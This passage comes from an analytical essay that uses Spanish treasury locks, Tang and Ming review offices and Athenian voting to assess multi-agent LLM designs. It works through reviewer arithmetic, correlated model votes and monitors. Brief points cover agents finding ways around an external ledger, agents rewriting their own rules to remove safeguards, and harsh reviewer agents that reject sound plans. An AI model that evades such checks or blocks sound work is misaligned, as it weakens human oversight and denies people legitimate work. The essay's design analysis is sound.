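The clerk is an addition, needed to turn each incoming invoice into a payment order. The accountant checks the ledger for earlier payments, the treasurer checks the bank details, and the witness asks the department that ordered the goods whether they arrived. Using different sources makes them less likely to make the same mistake. In Ecuador the last key-holder came from outside the treasury. The company could copy this by using a person, or a model from a different developer, as the witness.

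The accountant's role prompt might read: "You are the accountant. Look in the ledger for an earlier payment of this invoice. Vote to approve or reject, and give your reason. If you cannot open the ledger, reject."

The loop guard has to stay off. If the company later let the clerk resubmit rejected invoices, the guard would eventually force an approval, and anyone persistent enough could open the chest. An agent that fails to answer also has to count as refusing. In the Athenian system of Fei and colleagues, a voter that fails abstains. Under that rule, two keys could be enough to open the treasury's chest if one agent crashed.

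For example, the company might receive an invoice for €2,400 that it already paid in March. The program starts at Request, where the clerk writes a payment order and returns "next". At Keys, the program calls all three key-holders. The treasurer and the witness approve, because the bank details are right and the goods arrived, but the accountant finds the March payment and rejects. The program looks up "reject" at Keys, moves to End and stops. The accountant's reason stays in the history for a person to read.

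None of this protects the money if the treasurer agent also has the bank password. A separate payment program should hold the password and pay only when all three key-holders have approved the same amount to the same account. Richard son of Nigel says that Exchequer officials paid out the sum named in the king's writ, which was a similar safeguard.

Marsden and colleagues tested barriers of this kind in their simulated settlement, where a ledger outside the agents accepted or refused every act. They disabled parts of the agents' reasoning, shut agents down in the middle of tasks, replaced them with a language model and gave them false reports. Agents that believed a false report made 5,455 attempts to act on it, and the ledger refused every one. The ledger prevented invalid acts but didn't improve the agents' decisions, and the refused attempts still wasted about 900 actions per run. The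 experiment gave no agent a reason to look for a way around the ledger, though a dishonest treasurer would have one.

### What the specification leaves out

The locks were only one of the measures meant to keep treasury officials honest. Before taking office, an accountant or treasurer had to deposit a bond, which only a wealthy person could afford. In Quito, each earned 1,000 to 1,500 pesos a year. A key-holder who gave his key to someone else could lose his post and half his property. G has no element for bonds, salaries or these penalties. A designer can remove an agent, but the agent has no salary or property to lose, and its replacement may be an identical copy.

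A governance proposal also called *Institutional AI* (2026) holds that rules differ from norms because rules specify a penalty for violations. Its specification therefore includes sanctions and ways to detect violations. The market study, *Institutional AI*, draws a related distinction between hard limits on what agents can do and enforcement by monitoring and sanctions. G has hard limits and an optional monitor, but no sanctions. CivAgent also needs substitutes for sanctions, and translates Qin collective punishment into strict output formats and validation rules.

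For some offences a hard limit works better than a penalty. The Spanish crown had to punish officials for lending keys because a lock opens for anyone who has the key. A payment program can check which agent sent each approval. But a hard limit can't make a key-holder read an invoice carefully. The accountant in Quito may have done so because he feared losing his post, while the agent has only its role prompt to make it careful.

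The crown also tried to keep its officials from developing a common interest. It barred them from trade, mining and other government posts, and from marrying their children or other close relatives to other treasury officials. Three copies of one model are far more alike than officials related by marriage, and G does not rule out using such copies, because it lists the roles and prompts but not the models that fill them.

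Custom is harder to write down. Richard son of Nigel thought that the skill of the Exchequer lay more in judging doubtful cases than in arithmetic, and that some kinds of doubt had not yet come up. Even detailed laws left room for habit. Jara and TePaske found that some Spanish accountants recorded money still owed as income, while others subtracted the costs of collection before recording anything. When the crown introduced double-entry bookkeeping in 1787, accountants almost everywhere in Spanish America found it too difficult, and the old method returned after three years. Agents would have the advantage of switching as soon as someone changed a file, but they would also lose any good habits that nobody had written into the file.

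Wars and local emergencies also led treasury officials to spend money that the crown had reserved for other purposes, and the auditors in Lima often fell years behind. From 1633 the crown sold treasury posts in Peru to raise money, which weakened its control over those posts and eventually reduced its revenue. A strongbox could keep all three of its locks through these changes. Similarly, the company's specification could stay the same after a manager told the key-holders to clear every invoice by Friday, or replaced the witness with a cheaper model.

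## What does the Tang review bureaucracy offer as a design?

Developers who copy the Tang court mostly want its veto. One office wrote the emperor's orders, another could send them back, and a third carried them out. Much of the evidence for how this worked comes from historians of the Song dynasty (960–1279), who recorded both the rules and the ways people got round them. These historians were officials who thought emperors should listen to officials, so they had a reason to preserve stories in which an objection turned out well.

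### How a decree was made

Six drafters in the Secretariat wrote the emperor's decrees. On important military and state business, each first gave a separate signed opinion, according to the *Zizhi Tongjian* (1084), a chronicle by the Song statesman Sima Guang. The heads of the Secretariat then reviewed the result. For the more formal kinds of decree, the emperor dated the draft, and the Chancellery checked it and resubmitted it to him for final approval.

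Four supervising secretaries in the Chancellery did most of the checking. If they thought a decree unsuitable, they could write corrections on the document and return it to the emperor, according to Ouyang Xiu and Song Qi's *New History of the Tang* (1060). They also checked the proposals that other offices sent to the throne. Once a decree had passed, the Department of State Affairs sent it to the ministry responsible: Personnel, Revenue, Rites, War, Justice or Works.

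The Chancellery could therefore object to what the emperor wanted. The Chancellery agent in Edict only checks whether the Secretariat has broken the user's order into a complete and sound set of tasks. Suppose the user wants to rank engineers by how many lines of code they wrote that week. A plan that counts the lines correctly would pass this check, even though the ranking is a bad idea.

### What happened in practice

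The Tang reviewers did not always do their job. In 629 Emperor Taizong, whom Edict's developers credit with the insight behind their design, complained that the Secretariat and the Chancellery had lately done nothing but agree with him. He said anybody could do the work if it only meant passing documents along. The officials had the power to object, but the emperor controlled their careers. A reviewing agent has no career to protect, but it also approves almost everything if its prompt is vague.

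When a reviewer did object, someone had to end the deadlock. In 626 Taizong agreed to conscript youths under eighteen if they were big enough, and his adviser Wei Zheng refused several times to sign the decree. Taizong angrily summoned him, heard him argue that the government was breaking its word to the people, and gave up the plan. Wei Zheng's refusals had only delayed the decree, and the matter was settled when he spoke with the emperor who wanted it. (CivAgent credits Wei Zheng with more than 200 vetoes, but that figure seems to count his pieces of advice.)

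The chief ministers also tried to settle disagreements before anyone wrote a decree. The heads of the departments, and later other officials with the rank of chief minister, met in a hall at the Chancellery to discuss business. Sima Guang explained these meetings as a remedy for daily disputes between drafters and reviewers that left matters undecided. His explanation is plausible, though it also supported his wish to merge the two departments in his own day. The hall moved to the Secretariat in 683. In 723 the chief minister Zhang Yue turned it into a joint office called the Secretariat-Chancellery, with five sections of its own. CivAgent dates the merger to the late Tang, but it happened 184 years before the dynasty ended.

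An agent designer could copy the joint meeting by letting the planner and the reviewer discuss the weekly report before the planner writes anything. The reviewer would then find less to reject. But a reviewer who helped choose the plan is less likely to notice something that both of them forgot.

Some review continued after the merger. Around 809 a supervising secretary named Li Fan was still writing his objections directly on decrees. When a clerk suggested that he attach a separate sheet, Li replied that his objection would then be a mere report. But because of the merger, the most senior officials now decided policy together and had less reason to send it back to each other.

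Rulers could bypass the procedure when they found it inconvenient. In 687 Wu Zetian, then ruling as empress dowager, sent an official with an order to investigate the chief minister Liu Yizhi. When Liu asked how anyone could call it a decree if it had not passed through the two departments, she ordered him to kill himself. Under her son Zhongzong, members of the imperial family sold government posts for 300,000 coins each and sent the appointments to the Secretariat in envelopes sealed at a slant, which marked them as outside the normal procedure. From 738, scholars in a palace academy drafted many of the most important decrees, so these no longer started in the Secretariat.

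Software can block some of these routes, for instance by refusing any order without a recorded approval. But whoever runs the software can change that rule, which is much easier than removing Liu was.

### What Edict enforces

Edict has twelve agents: the Crown Prince, the three departments, the six ministries, a seventh "ministry" that prepares a daily news briefing, and one that the developers keep only for compatibility. Each agent has its own workspace and can run on its own model. The user can follow tasks on a dashboard and stop, cancel or resume them.

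Two mechanisms in the software hold the design together. One is a permission matrix, which lists who may send messages to whom:

| Sender | May write to |
|---|---|
| Crown Prince | Secretariat |
| Secretariat | Crown Prince, Chancellery, State Affairs |
| Chancellery | Secretariat, State Affairs |
| State Affairs | Secretariat, Chancellery, all ministries |
| Ministries | State Affairs |

The other is a state machine, which lists the statuses a task can have and the permitted moves between them. A task goes from triage to planning, then to review, then to "assigned", "executing" and "done". A veto at review sends the task back to planning.

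The matrix limits which agents can communicate directly with the ministries. The Crown Prince can't give an order directly to the finance agent, and the finance agent can communicate with the documentation agent only through the Department of State Affairs. But the matrix doesn't make review compulsory, because the Secretariat may write directly to State Affairs. If the Secretariat sent State Affairs an unreviewed plan for the weekly report with a note to start work, the matrix would allow the message.

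Compulsory review has to come from the state machine, whose only path from planning to "assigned" goes through review. This works only if the ministries start in response to a change in a task's status, and would fail if a message from State Affairs alone could start them. The state machine tracks a task's status but not the text of its plan, so to ensure that the ministries carry out the plan the Chancellery approved, a designer would have to store the approved version and make State Affairs read it from there. Deleting the link between the Secretariat and State Affairs would be a simple extra precaution.

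Neither mechanism lets the reviewer contact the user. Only the Secretariat may write to the Crown Prince, so if the Chancellery thinks the order itself is the problem, it has to tell the Secretariat, whose plan it has just rejected. Wei Zheng's dispute ended when Taizong called him in, but a user of Edict would first have to notice the trouble on the dashboard.

Edict's developers also overstate what the veto can do. Their slogan describes nine agents checking each other's work, but only the Chancellery has a veto. They say that it rejects "subpar output", but it reviews the plan before any ministry starts work, and a task then goes from "executing" to "done" without another review. If the finance agent adds up the invoices wrongly, a good plan will still produce a wrong report. The Ministry of Justice can check code or scan for security problems, but only if the plan gives it that job.

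The Tang precedent supports a second check, on results, since the supervising secretaries also read what the ministries sent up. Results are in some ways easier to review than plans, because a reviewer can run finished code or re-add a column of figures, while a plan consists mostly of intentions.

Edict's developers say that mandatory review makes their system reliable on complex tasks, but they report no measurements to support this. The project's software tests check things such as whether task titles are cleaned up properly and whether the state machine is consistent. Three worked examples, including the weekly report, show what the system does by giving the plan, the reviewer's comments and the result, but they don't include a comparison with one agent doing the same jobs alone. JingYu makes an even bolder claim, that users get "guaranteed, hallucination-free reliability" in return for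 giving up speed and low cost, and it offers no measurements either.

### The Tang system in the controlled comparison

Fei and colleagues tested a Tang design other than Edict. On the same set of tasks, it ranked first of eight systems with one model and last with another, so the design doesn't make agents reliable by itself.

Their version sends rejected plans back to the Secretariat, as Edict does. It also has an "imperial override" transition, which sounds like Taizong stepping in and offers a way out of the loop. Even with the override, one model's Chancellery kept rejecting plans until most tasks ran out of steps.

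The ministries' shared stage succeeds only if all six do. If each succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all six succeed only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Edict's dispatcher uses only the ministries that a task needs. The weekly report needs two, finance and documentation, and at the same rate both would succeed about 90% of the time. A ministry with nothing to do can presumably succeed by reporting that, but it still requires a model call.

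The system's only gate checks plans. Adding a second gate for finished work would raise the gate density from 0.17 to 0.29. It would also allow a fairer test of what Edict's developers say about output, because researchers could run the tasks with a gate before the work, after it, in both places or in neither.

### How much can a review loop do?

Suppose that 20% of the Secretariat's plans are faulty, and that the Chancellery catches 80% of the faulty ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 plans, it approves 76, made up of 72 good plans and 4 faulty ones, so 5.3% of approved plans are faulty. It sends the other 24 back, and a task needs about 1.3 rounds on average (1 ÷ 0.76).

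In general, if *f* is the share of plans that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty plans that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of good plans that it wrongly rejects, then

- the chance that a plan passes in any one round is *p* = *f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*);
- the share of approved plans that are faulty is *f*(1 − *c*) ÷ *p*;
- the average number of rounds is 1 ÷ *p*.

The table applies this to several reviewers, with 20% of plans faulty each time.

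| Reviewer | Faulty plans caught | Good plans rejected | Faulty share of approved plans | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% | 1 |
| Competent | 80% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.3 |
| Weak | 40% | 10% | 14.3% | 1.2 |
| Harsh | 80% | 50% | 9.1% | 2.3 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 20% | 2 |

The weak reviewer adds nearly as much work as the competent one and removes far fewer faulty plans. The harsh reviewer catches just as many faulty plans as the competent one, but it rejects so many good ones that the approved plans are worse on average, and it takes almost twice as many rounds. A reviewer that flips a coin doubles the work and improves nothing. A designer should therefore measure how often a reviewer rejects good plans as well as how often it catches bad ones, because telling the Chancellery to be stricter could easily raise both rates.

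All these figures assume that each redraft has the same 20% chance of being faulty, whatever happened before. A planner that learns from the reviewer's comments will do better, while one that keeps making the same mistake will do much worse. As an extreme case, suppose that the planner always produces a faulty plan for 20% of tasks, and the competent reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching it each time. With no limit on rounds, all of these faulty plans eventually get through, after five rounds on average, so 20% of approved plans are faulty, the same as with no reviewer.

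A limit on the number of rounds helps in this case. If a task goes to a person after three rejections, that person receives about half of the faulty plans, and the faulty share of approved plans falls to 10.9%. If the reviewer consistently rejects the same faulty plan, the plan never gets through, but without a limit the task never finishes.

Much depends on how the planner responds to a rejection. CivAgent's Tang design requires the reviewer to give reasons and the planner to address each one before resubmitting. This seems sensible, since a planner that knows why its plan was rejected is less likely to repeat the mistake. CivAgent also forbids the reviewer to change the text, although the Tang's supervising secretaries could. Letting the reviewer make corrections would save a round of review, but nobody else would check those corrections.

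CivAgent also gives the drafting and the reviewing to models from different companies, on the theory that their biases are probably unrelated. This would matter because a reviewer that shares the planner's blind spots will catch a smaller share of the planner's actual mistakes than of faulty plans in general. It may therefore do well in a test but review poorly in practice.

### Giving the reviewer different information

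A designer can also make the reviewer different by controlling what it sees. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system for writing documents that does this. A Composer agent writes a draft from a set of sources. A Corroborator, which can read the same sources, checks every factual claim against them and sends the draft back if any claim lacks support. A Critic, which can't read the sources, then scores the draft from 0 to 100 on how well it argues its case and meets the assignment. A draft that scores at least 85 is usually accepted. If the score is lower, the Composer revises the draft using both reviewers' comments.

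The Critic can't see the sources because a reader who knows the evidence can easily fill in gaps that the draft leaves open. Waites compares this to blind peer review, except that a human reviewer can cheat. The Critic has no tool for opening the source files, so its role prompt doesn't have to tell it not to. Restricting access gives the two reviewers different jobs in a way that Edict's matrix doesn't, because a rule about who may write to whom doesn't determine what each agent knows.

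Waites ran 474 writing tasks through the system in early 2026, all on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and 327 finished successfully at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator flagged 381 of 733 drafts (52%) for containing at least one fabricated or unsupported claim. Tasks took an average of 4.3 rounds to be accepted, compared with 1.3 in the example above. If every round had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 23%.

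Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of genuine quality control, but it is weak evidence, because a reviewer flipping a coin would also reject about half. To find out whether the Corroborator rejected the right drafts, people would have to check a sample of its verdicts.

Some individual verdicts look right. When the agents had to describe their own system, the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row. One draft said that agents routinely used stored labels to find earlier work, and the Corroborator pointed out that they had no documented tool for doing so. Another generalised from a single case in which a user had asked for such a search. Fluent writers make mistakes like these, and comparing a draft with its sources can catch them.

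The other headline figure is a 79% average improvement in quality, based on 98 tasks with a full set of scores. In points, the average rise was about 25. The percentage is larger partly because low first scores inflate it. A draft that goes from 28 to 92, for example, has improved by 229%. More seriously, the Critic both scores the drafts and decides when they are good enough. Tasks normally continue until the score reaches 85, so successful ones end with a high score whether or not a human reader would see any improvement.

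In one task, Waites asked for a literature summary but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. The Composer next asked for clarification, then produced a plain bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28. On the fourth attempt, the Composer refused to invent anything and suggested four alternatives. The Critic scored this at 85 and a more developed version at 92.

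Waites says that nobody instructed the agents to behave in this way. Nobody told them to make this particular proposal, but the Composer's role prompt forbids fabrication, and all the agents are told to admit uncertainty. The system was also writing the paper about itself at the time and had read the theory behind it. In the university's record of an earlier draft, Waites notes that the system, when given that draft as a reference, asked of its own accord to add a case study on honest refusal. An earlier task, in which the agents had not seen the theory, went in a similar direction. So the feedback probably helped, but the prompts and the theory may explain much of the behaviour.

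Waites acknowledges the lack of a controlled comparison and proposes two. One would give all the work to a single agent. The other would give the Critic a tool for opening the sources but tell it not to use it, which would show whether removing the tool matters or an instruction is enough. A third comparison, in which the Critic reads the sources freely, would also be useful. Without it, nobody can tell whether withholding the sources from the Critic improves the documents.

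### Inspectors and parallel offices

Besides the Chancellery, the Censorate also acted as a check on Tang officials. It stood outside the three departments, sent inspectors to the ministries and the provinces, and could accuse officials of wrongdoing. In a story from the early eighth century, the head of the Censorate complained that his inspectors were making accusations without consulting him. One of them, Xiao Zhizhong, replied that inspectors served the emperor directly, and asked whom he should consult if he wanted to accuse the head himself.

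The monitor agent in the framework of Fei and colleagues has some of this independence, since it watches from outside the normal chain of work. Their Tang system has no monitor, although the real Tang had a Censorate, and this may be a missed opportunity. An agent that could see the whole record might notice that the Chancellery had rejected the same plan five times for the same reason, which is not part of the planner's or the reviewer's job. However, the monitor can force a decision, while a Tang inspector made accusations and left the judgement to others. A designer who wants to stay closer to the original would let the monitor only alert the user.

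Another way of checking, drawn from Ming institutions, is to have two offices assess the same thing separately. AI Court recommends its Ming arrangement over its Tang one, and LeoLin990405, CivAgent's developer, gives the fullest argument for it. Under the Ming, scholars in the Grand Secretariat read each report to the throne and attached a suggested reply. Eunuchs in the Directorate of Ceremonial then wrote the official answer in red ink on the emperor's behalf. LeoLin990405 compares this to N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a computer compares the results. On this view, two offices with such different training were unlikely to share the same biases, so their agreement was a good sign.

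But in LeoLin990405's description, the eunuchs saw the suggested reply before they wrote anything, and could accept it, send it back or rewrite it. They were therefore a second reviewer with unusual powers, much closer to the Chancellery than to an independent team. Agents that copied this procedure exactly would have the same weakness, because the second model might simply accept the first model's answer.

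The Ming courts had two offices that worked more separately. *明代地方司法覆核制度考實* (Shi Yuyang, 2023), a study of how the Ming reviewed local criminal cases, describes two parallel channels. Provincial administrative offices sent their serious cases to the Ministry of Justice, and provincial surveillance offices sent theirs to the Censorate. Both then passed the cases on to a third body, the Court of Judicial Review. A case's route determined which office reviewed it, so the two offices divided the work and did not normally judge the same case. This is a useful model for handling many cases, but the second office doesn't provide a second opinion.

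A designer who wants independent opinions has to give two agents the same plan and hide each one's answer from the other. If both are competent reviewers of the kind in the table and their mistakes are unrelated, both would approve about 66% of plans, and only 1.2% of those would be faulty. Both would reject about 14%. They would disagree on the remaining 21%, and someone would have to settle those cases.

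### Will users keep the reviewer?

JingYu predicts that users will get tired of paying for rejections and rewrite the Chancellery's prompt, just as Ming and Qing rulers took away the bureaucracy's veto. CivAgent's developer instead concludes that a reviewing agent will be hard to remove once people rely on it for compliance and for deciding who is to blame. The developer bases this on the Song dynasty, when officials who benefited from the existing checks resisted the reformer Wang Anshi's attempt to reduce them.

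Both could be right about different users. Someone who runs Edict at home is both emperor and system administrator, and nobody else's job depends on the Chancellery. In a bank, the compliance department may have told a regulator that every payment plan goes through review, and an engineer who removed the reviewer would have to explain why. CivAgent's prediction assumes that some people have an interest in the check. The agents have no such interest, so they won't resist a home user who removes the Chancellery.

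Whether removing the reviewer is a mistake depends on the task. Suppose drafting a plan and reviewing one each take one model call, with equal compute. Each task then needs one planning call without a reviewer and about 2.6 calls with the competent reviewer, who reduces the share of faulty plans from 20% to 5.3%. Preventing one faulty plan takes about 11 extra calls with the competent reviewer and about 24 with the weak one. Eleven extra calls are worth making if a faulty plan would have several ministries do an afternoon's useless work or send money to the wrong supplier.

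For small jobs, review costs more than it saves. Edict's developers insist that every command must pass through review, with "no exceptions". But if the command is to rename a file, a faulty plan wastes one or two calls, and the user can see and fix the mistake. Switching off the Chancellery for that kind of work is a sensible way to save money.

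## What do the Athenian assembly and other deliberative bodies offer?

In a Tang-style system, only the Chancellery checks plans for mistakes. Classical Athens put its decisions to thousands of citizens, and designers who copy it hope that many judgements together will be better than one. Whether they are better depends mostly on how often the voters make the same mistakes.

### How Athens made decisions

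Athenian democracy took shape after a revolution in 508 BC, when the reformer Cleisthenes divided the citizens into ten new tribes. Each year every tribe sent 50 men, picked by lot, to a Council of 500, which set the agenda for the assembly and oversaw much of the daily work of government. All adult male citizens could speak and vote in the assembly. About 30,000 men were eligible, out of a population of perhaps a quarter of a million, and around 6,000 usually came.

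Juries of several hundred citizens, also picked by lot, sat in the courts. They heard both sides and voted by secret ballot, without discussing the case first. They could overrule the assembly through an action called the *graphe paranomon*, in which any citizen could challenge a decree he thought unlawful and a majority of the jurors could quash it, as Hansen explains in *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens* (2010). The decree's proposer then usually paid a fine, although thousands of others had voted for it. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes also paid a fine, which discouraged frivolous cases.

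### Did Athens succeed by pooling knowledge?

The historian Josiah Ober argued in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008) that these institutions gathered useful knowledge from citizens all over Athenian territory and spread it among them. The council is the best example. Cleisthenes built each tribe out of villages and neighbourhoods from the coast, the inland farms and the city. In *Learning from Athens*, Ober imagines a councillor called Poseidippos from Prasiai, a coastal village that sent three men a year. When he arrives, he knows two of the 49 others in his tribe's delegation. Over the year he learns about pottery exports from the city men and olive growing from the inland men, and finds out whose advice to trust on which subject. Other councillors do the same, and the council ends up with access to much of what Athenians know.

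However, people don't always share what they know. In *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, Ober says that to pool knowledge, a large group needs incentives for people to speak up, an easy way for them to do so, and a way to sort useful information from the rest. A decree of 325 BC, which sent warships to a new base in the Adriatic, shows how Athens provided incentives. It promised golden crowns to the first three captains to bring their ships to the dock, and set a fine of 10,000 drachmas for anyone who neglected his duties.

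Ober's evidence that democratic institutions made Athens successful comes partly from comparison. There were about 1,000 Greek city-states with broadly similar cultures and resources, and Athens outperformed all the others on measures such as public building and the acceptance of its coins abroad. Within Athens, participation widened before the state became more capable. This is better evidence than how long the institutions lasted, but Athens also had silver mines and, for part of the fifth century, collected tribute from an empire. Ober replies that the democracy came before the empire, and that the city was as rich as ever a century after the empire's peak. This reply addresses the tribute better than the silver, which paid for the fleet that defeated Persia in 480 BC. Ober also found that some democracies did much better than others, so voting by itself was not enough.

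The account of how knowledge spread is less certain. Poseidippos is invented, because no councillor left a detailed record of his year. Cammack (2020), in *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies*, also questions the common picture of the assembly as a public conversation. Cammack points out that the Greek verb for what an assembly did when it deliberated normally meant inward reflection. On this view, a few speakers gave advice and thousands of listeners each made up their own minds. This is compatible with Ober's account of the council, but it suggests a different design for agents. A designer would let one or two agents argue the case and have the rest vote separately, instead of having them all talk to each other.

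Such a vote can still go badly wrong, since everyone hears the same speeches. In 415 BC the assembly voted for an expedition against Sicily that ended in disaster. Ober counts this as a failure of knowledge. The democracy collapsed briefly in 411 and again in 404. In *Athens*, Carugati and Ober attribute the breakdown to a loss of legitimacy after such failures, and ultimately to a basic defect in how the Athenians had designed their institutions.

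### Democratic rules in software

Ober has also worked with Jeremy Pitt, the computer scientist who turned Elinor Ostrom's principles into logical rules. *Democracy by Design* (Pitt and Ober, 2018) examines basic democracy, Ober's term for collective self-rule by a large and varied group of citizens. It doesn't presuppose modern ideas about individual rights. Pitt has described simulations in which agents took part in public life, made rules and entrenched them. A system built on the principles of basic democracy reduced the risks of rule by one agent, a small group or an oppressive majority. As with the Ostrom simulations, the result shows what the rules can do for agents that behave as programmed.

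The later paper *Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025) considers groups that include both people and software. It gives the example of a data centre where one agent tries to turn on as many processors as possible to get work done, and another tries to turn them off to save energy. With no outside authority to settle such conflicts, the members have to agree on rules. The paper lists eight things those rules should cover, including who may join, how members pool knowledge, how they appeal against a penalty and how they change the rules while the system is running.

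The Athenian assembly could vote to change how Athens governed itself, but the voters in agent systems modelled on it can't change their own system's rules. For example, they can approve or reject a plan for the weekly report, but they can't decide that such plans no longer need a vote. A designer may well prefer this limit, since agents that can rewrite the rules can also remove the safeguards.

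### How designers have translated Athens

CivAgent's Athens gives the same question to several agents and combines their answers. Its developer, LeoLin990405, matches the assembly to the vote, the council to an agent that filters proposals before the vote, and selection by lot to a random choice of agents. Ostracism, by which Athenians could vote to exile a politician for ten years, becomes a rule for rotating agents or reducing their weight. Models from different companies take the place of the ten tribes.

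Using models from different companies is a good idea, and mixing them within each team would follow Cleisthenes' design more closely than giving each company's model its own team. Each of his tribes was a cross-section of Athens. A team made up of copies of one company's model would be more like a single village, with the narrow outlook he was trying to overcome.

LeoLin990405 also recommends that agents debate and agree on a plan, and that a single agent then carry it out. This idea comes from the Mongols, whose chiefs met in council before the khan took command. The Vikings, who voted by striking their shields, inspired the suggestion that agents report how confident they are, so that votes from more confident agents count for more. This will help only if those agents are right more often, which a designer can check on questions with known answers.

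Fei and colleagues use ten agents. One makes a proposal, and seven citizen-voters vote on it at the same time. The voters have different political leanings and include a fiscal conservative, a security realist and a civil libertarian. If a majority approves, an executor named after the Athenian generals carries it out. An auditor named after the courts examines the case only if the executor raises a dispute. This arrangement never came first in their tests.

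The auditor is much harder to reach than an Athenian court was. Any citizen, including one who had just been outvoted, could prosecute a decree. In the agent version, a bad plan never reaches the auditor if the executor accepts it. Letting any outvoted agent call the auditor would be closer to Athenian practice, and would add a model call only when an agent did so.

Another problem is that all seven voters read the same task history and differ mainly in their role prompts, so the fiscal conservative has opinions about spending but doesn't know the accounts. If Ober is right, Athens gained more from a fisherman's knowledge of the coast than from his politics. For the weekly report, it would probably be more useful to give one voter the invoices, another the list of open faults and a third last week's report.

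The agent version also drops several features that helped the Athenian system work:

| Dropped feature | What it did in Athens | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The lot | Gave a varied sample of citizens and made jurors hard to bribe in advance | Draw the voters at random from a pool of different models |
| Thousands of voters | Brought in many kinds of experience and limited the effect of any one vote | More voters, if their mistakes differ |
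| Rotation | Kept councillors from forming a lasting group and taught many citizens about government | Change the voters between tasks and pass on written lessons |
| Speakers' liability | Gave a speaker a reason not to propose something unlawful | Keep a record of each proposer's failures and show it to voters |

The case for numbers is the easiest to check, because there is a theorem about it.

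### What voting can add

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the result now called the jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions. An odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. They vote independently, and each has the same chance *p*, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

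Suppose that each of seven voters is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least four of them are:

- exactly four are right: 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ = 22.7%
- exactly five: 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² = 31.8%
- exactly six: 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 = 24.7%
- all seven: 0.7⁷ = 8.2%

If seven voters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87.4% of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy when voters are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

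The improvement also depends on the voters being independent. If all seven always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single voter. Suppose they give a single shared answer 60% of the time, perhaps because of a common blind spot, and vote independently otherwise. The majority is then right 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 87.4%, or about 77% of the time. Even 6,000 voters couldn't raise this above 82%, because the shared answer would still be wrong 30% of the time.

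Researchers often express this as an effective number of voters. For *n* voters whose correctness has an average correlation of *ρ*, it is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). In the example *ρ* is 0.6, so the seven voters are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Real models can be even more correlated. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), models from three companies were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters when they made stock-market calls.

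LeoLin990405 states the theorem correctly but then concludes that combining agents improves accuracy as long as each is right more than half the time. This conclusion omits independence, the condition that agents are least likely to meet.

A designer can also use the margin of a vote to estimate how likely the majority is to be right. If the voters are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵈ), a formula that appears in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). With our seven voters, a 7–0 result is right 99.7% of the time, a 5–2 result 93%, and a 4–3 result 70%, which is no better than asking one voter. It would therefore make sense to send close votes to a person.

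### How many voters should have to agree?

Requiring everyone's consent can stop a parliament from passing laws, as happened in Poland-Lithuania. From 1652, individual deputies used the liberum veto to end sessions and cancel everything those sessions had passed. During the reign of Augustus III (1733–1763), almost every session ended without passing any laws.

Under the same rule, seven agents voting independently, each right 70% of the time, would unanimously approve a sound proposal only 8% of the time. The table shows how often proposals pass at each threshold, first with independent voters and then with voters who vote as a bloc 60% of the time.

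| Approvals needed | Sound, independent | Unsound, independent | Sound, correlated | Unsound, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 87.4% | 12.6% | 77% | 23% |
| 5 of 7 | 64.7% | 2.9% | 68% | 19% |
| 6 of 7 | 32.9% | 0.4% | 55% | 18% |
| 7 of 7 | 8.2% | 0.02% | 45% | 18% |

A higher voting threshold blocks many sound proposals. It protects strongly against unsound ones if the voters are independent, but much less if they are correlated. With correlated voters, going from a majority to unanimity blocks a further 32% of sound proposals but only a further 5% of unsound ones. A designer who responds to a mistake by requiring more approvals from the same model may therefore mostly add delay.

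Unanimity is more reasonable for a small group whose members rarely object without cause, such as the three key-holders of the treasury chest. It becomes impractical as the group grows. In a chamber of 200, if each member independently objects to a sound law 1% of the time, only 13% of sound laws will pass.

Historians dispute how far the veto caused the partitions of Poland by Russia, Prussia and Austria between 1772 and 1795. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use it and worked to keep it in place. Poland abolished it in 1791, and Russia invaded the following year, partly to undo the reform. The arithmetic is therefore a better reason to avoid unanimity than Poland's fate.

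Language models may also have the opposite problem from Polish deputies and agree too readily. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three copies of the small model Llama 3 8B discussed questions under seven decision rules. Under the rules that required them to converge on one answer, the agents did so after an average of 1.4 rounds. When each agent could approve as many answers as it liked, the agents approved so many that 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

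Raising the threshold for consensus made little difference to accuracy. On a general knowledge test, the score was 53.2% with a majority, 54.6% with a two-thirds rule and 54.2% with unanimity. With three agents, a majority and two-thirds both require two votes, so the comparison isn't very informative. Stricter rules did help when the text didn't contain an answer to the question, where it is useful for one doubter to be able to hold up the others.

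The researchers recommend consensus for questions of knowledge, where it was 2.8 percentage points better on average, and voting for reasoning, where it was 13.2 points better. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from a set of murder mysteries on which voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%, and the small model had trouble following the instructions for the consensus version. A larger model followed them and showed no such gap.

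### Does discussion improve on a vote?

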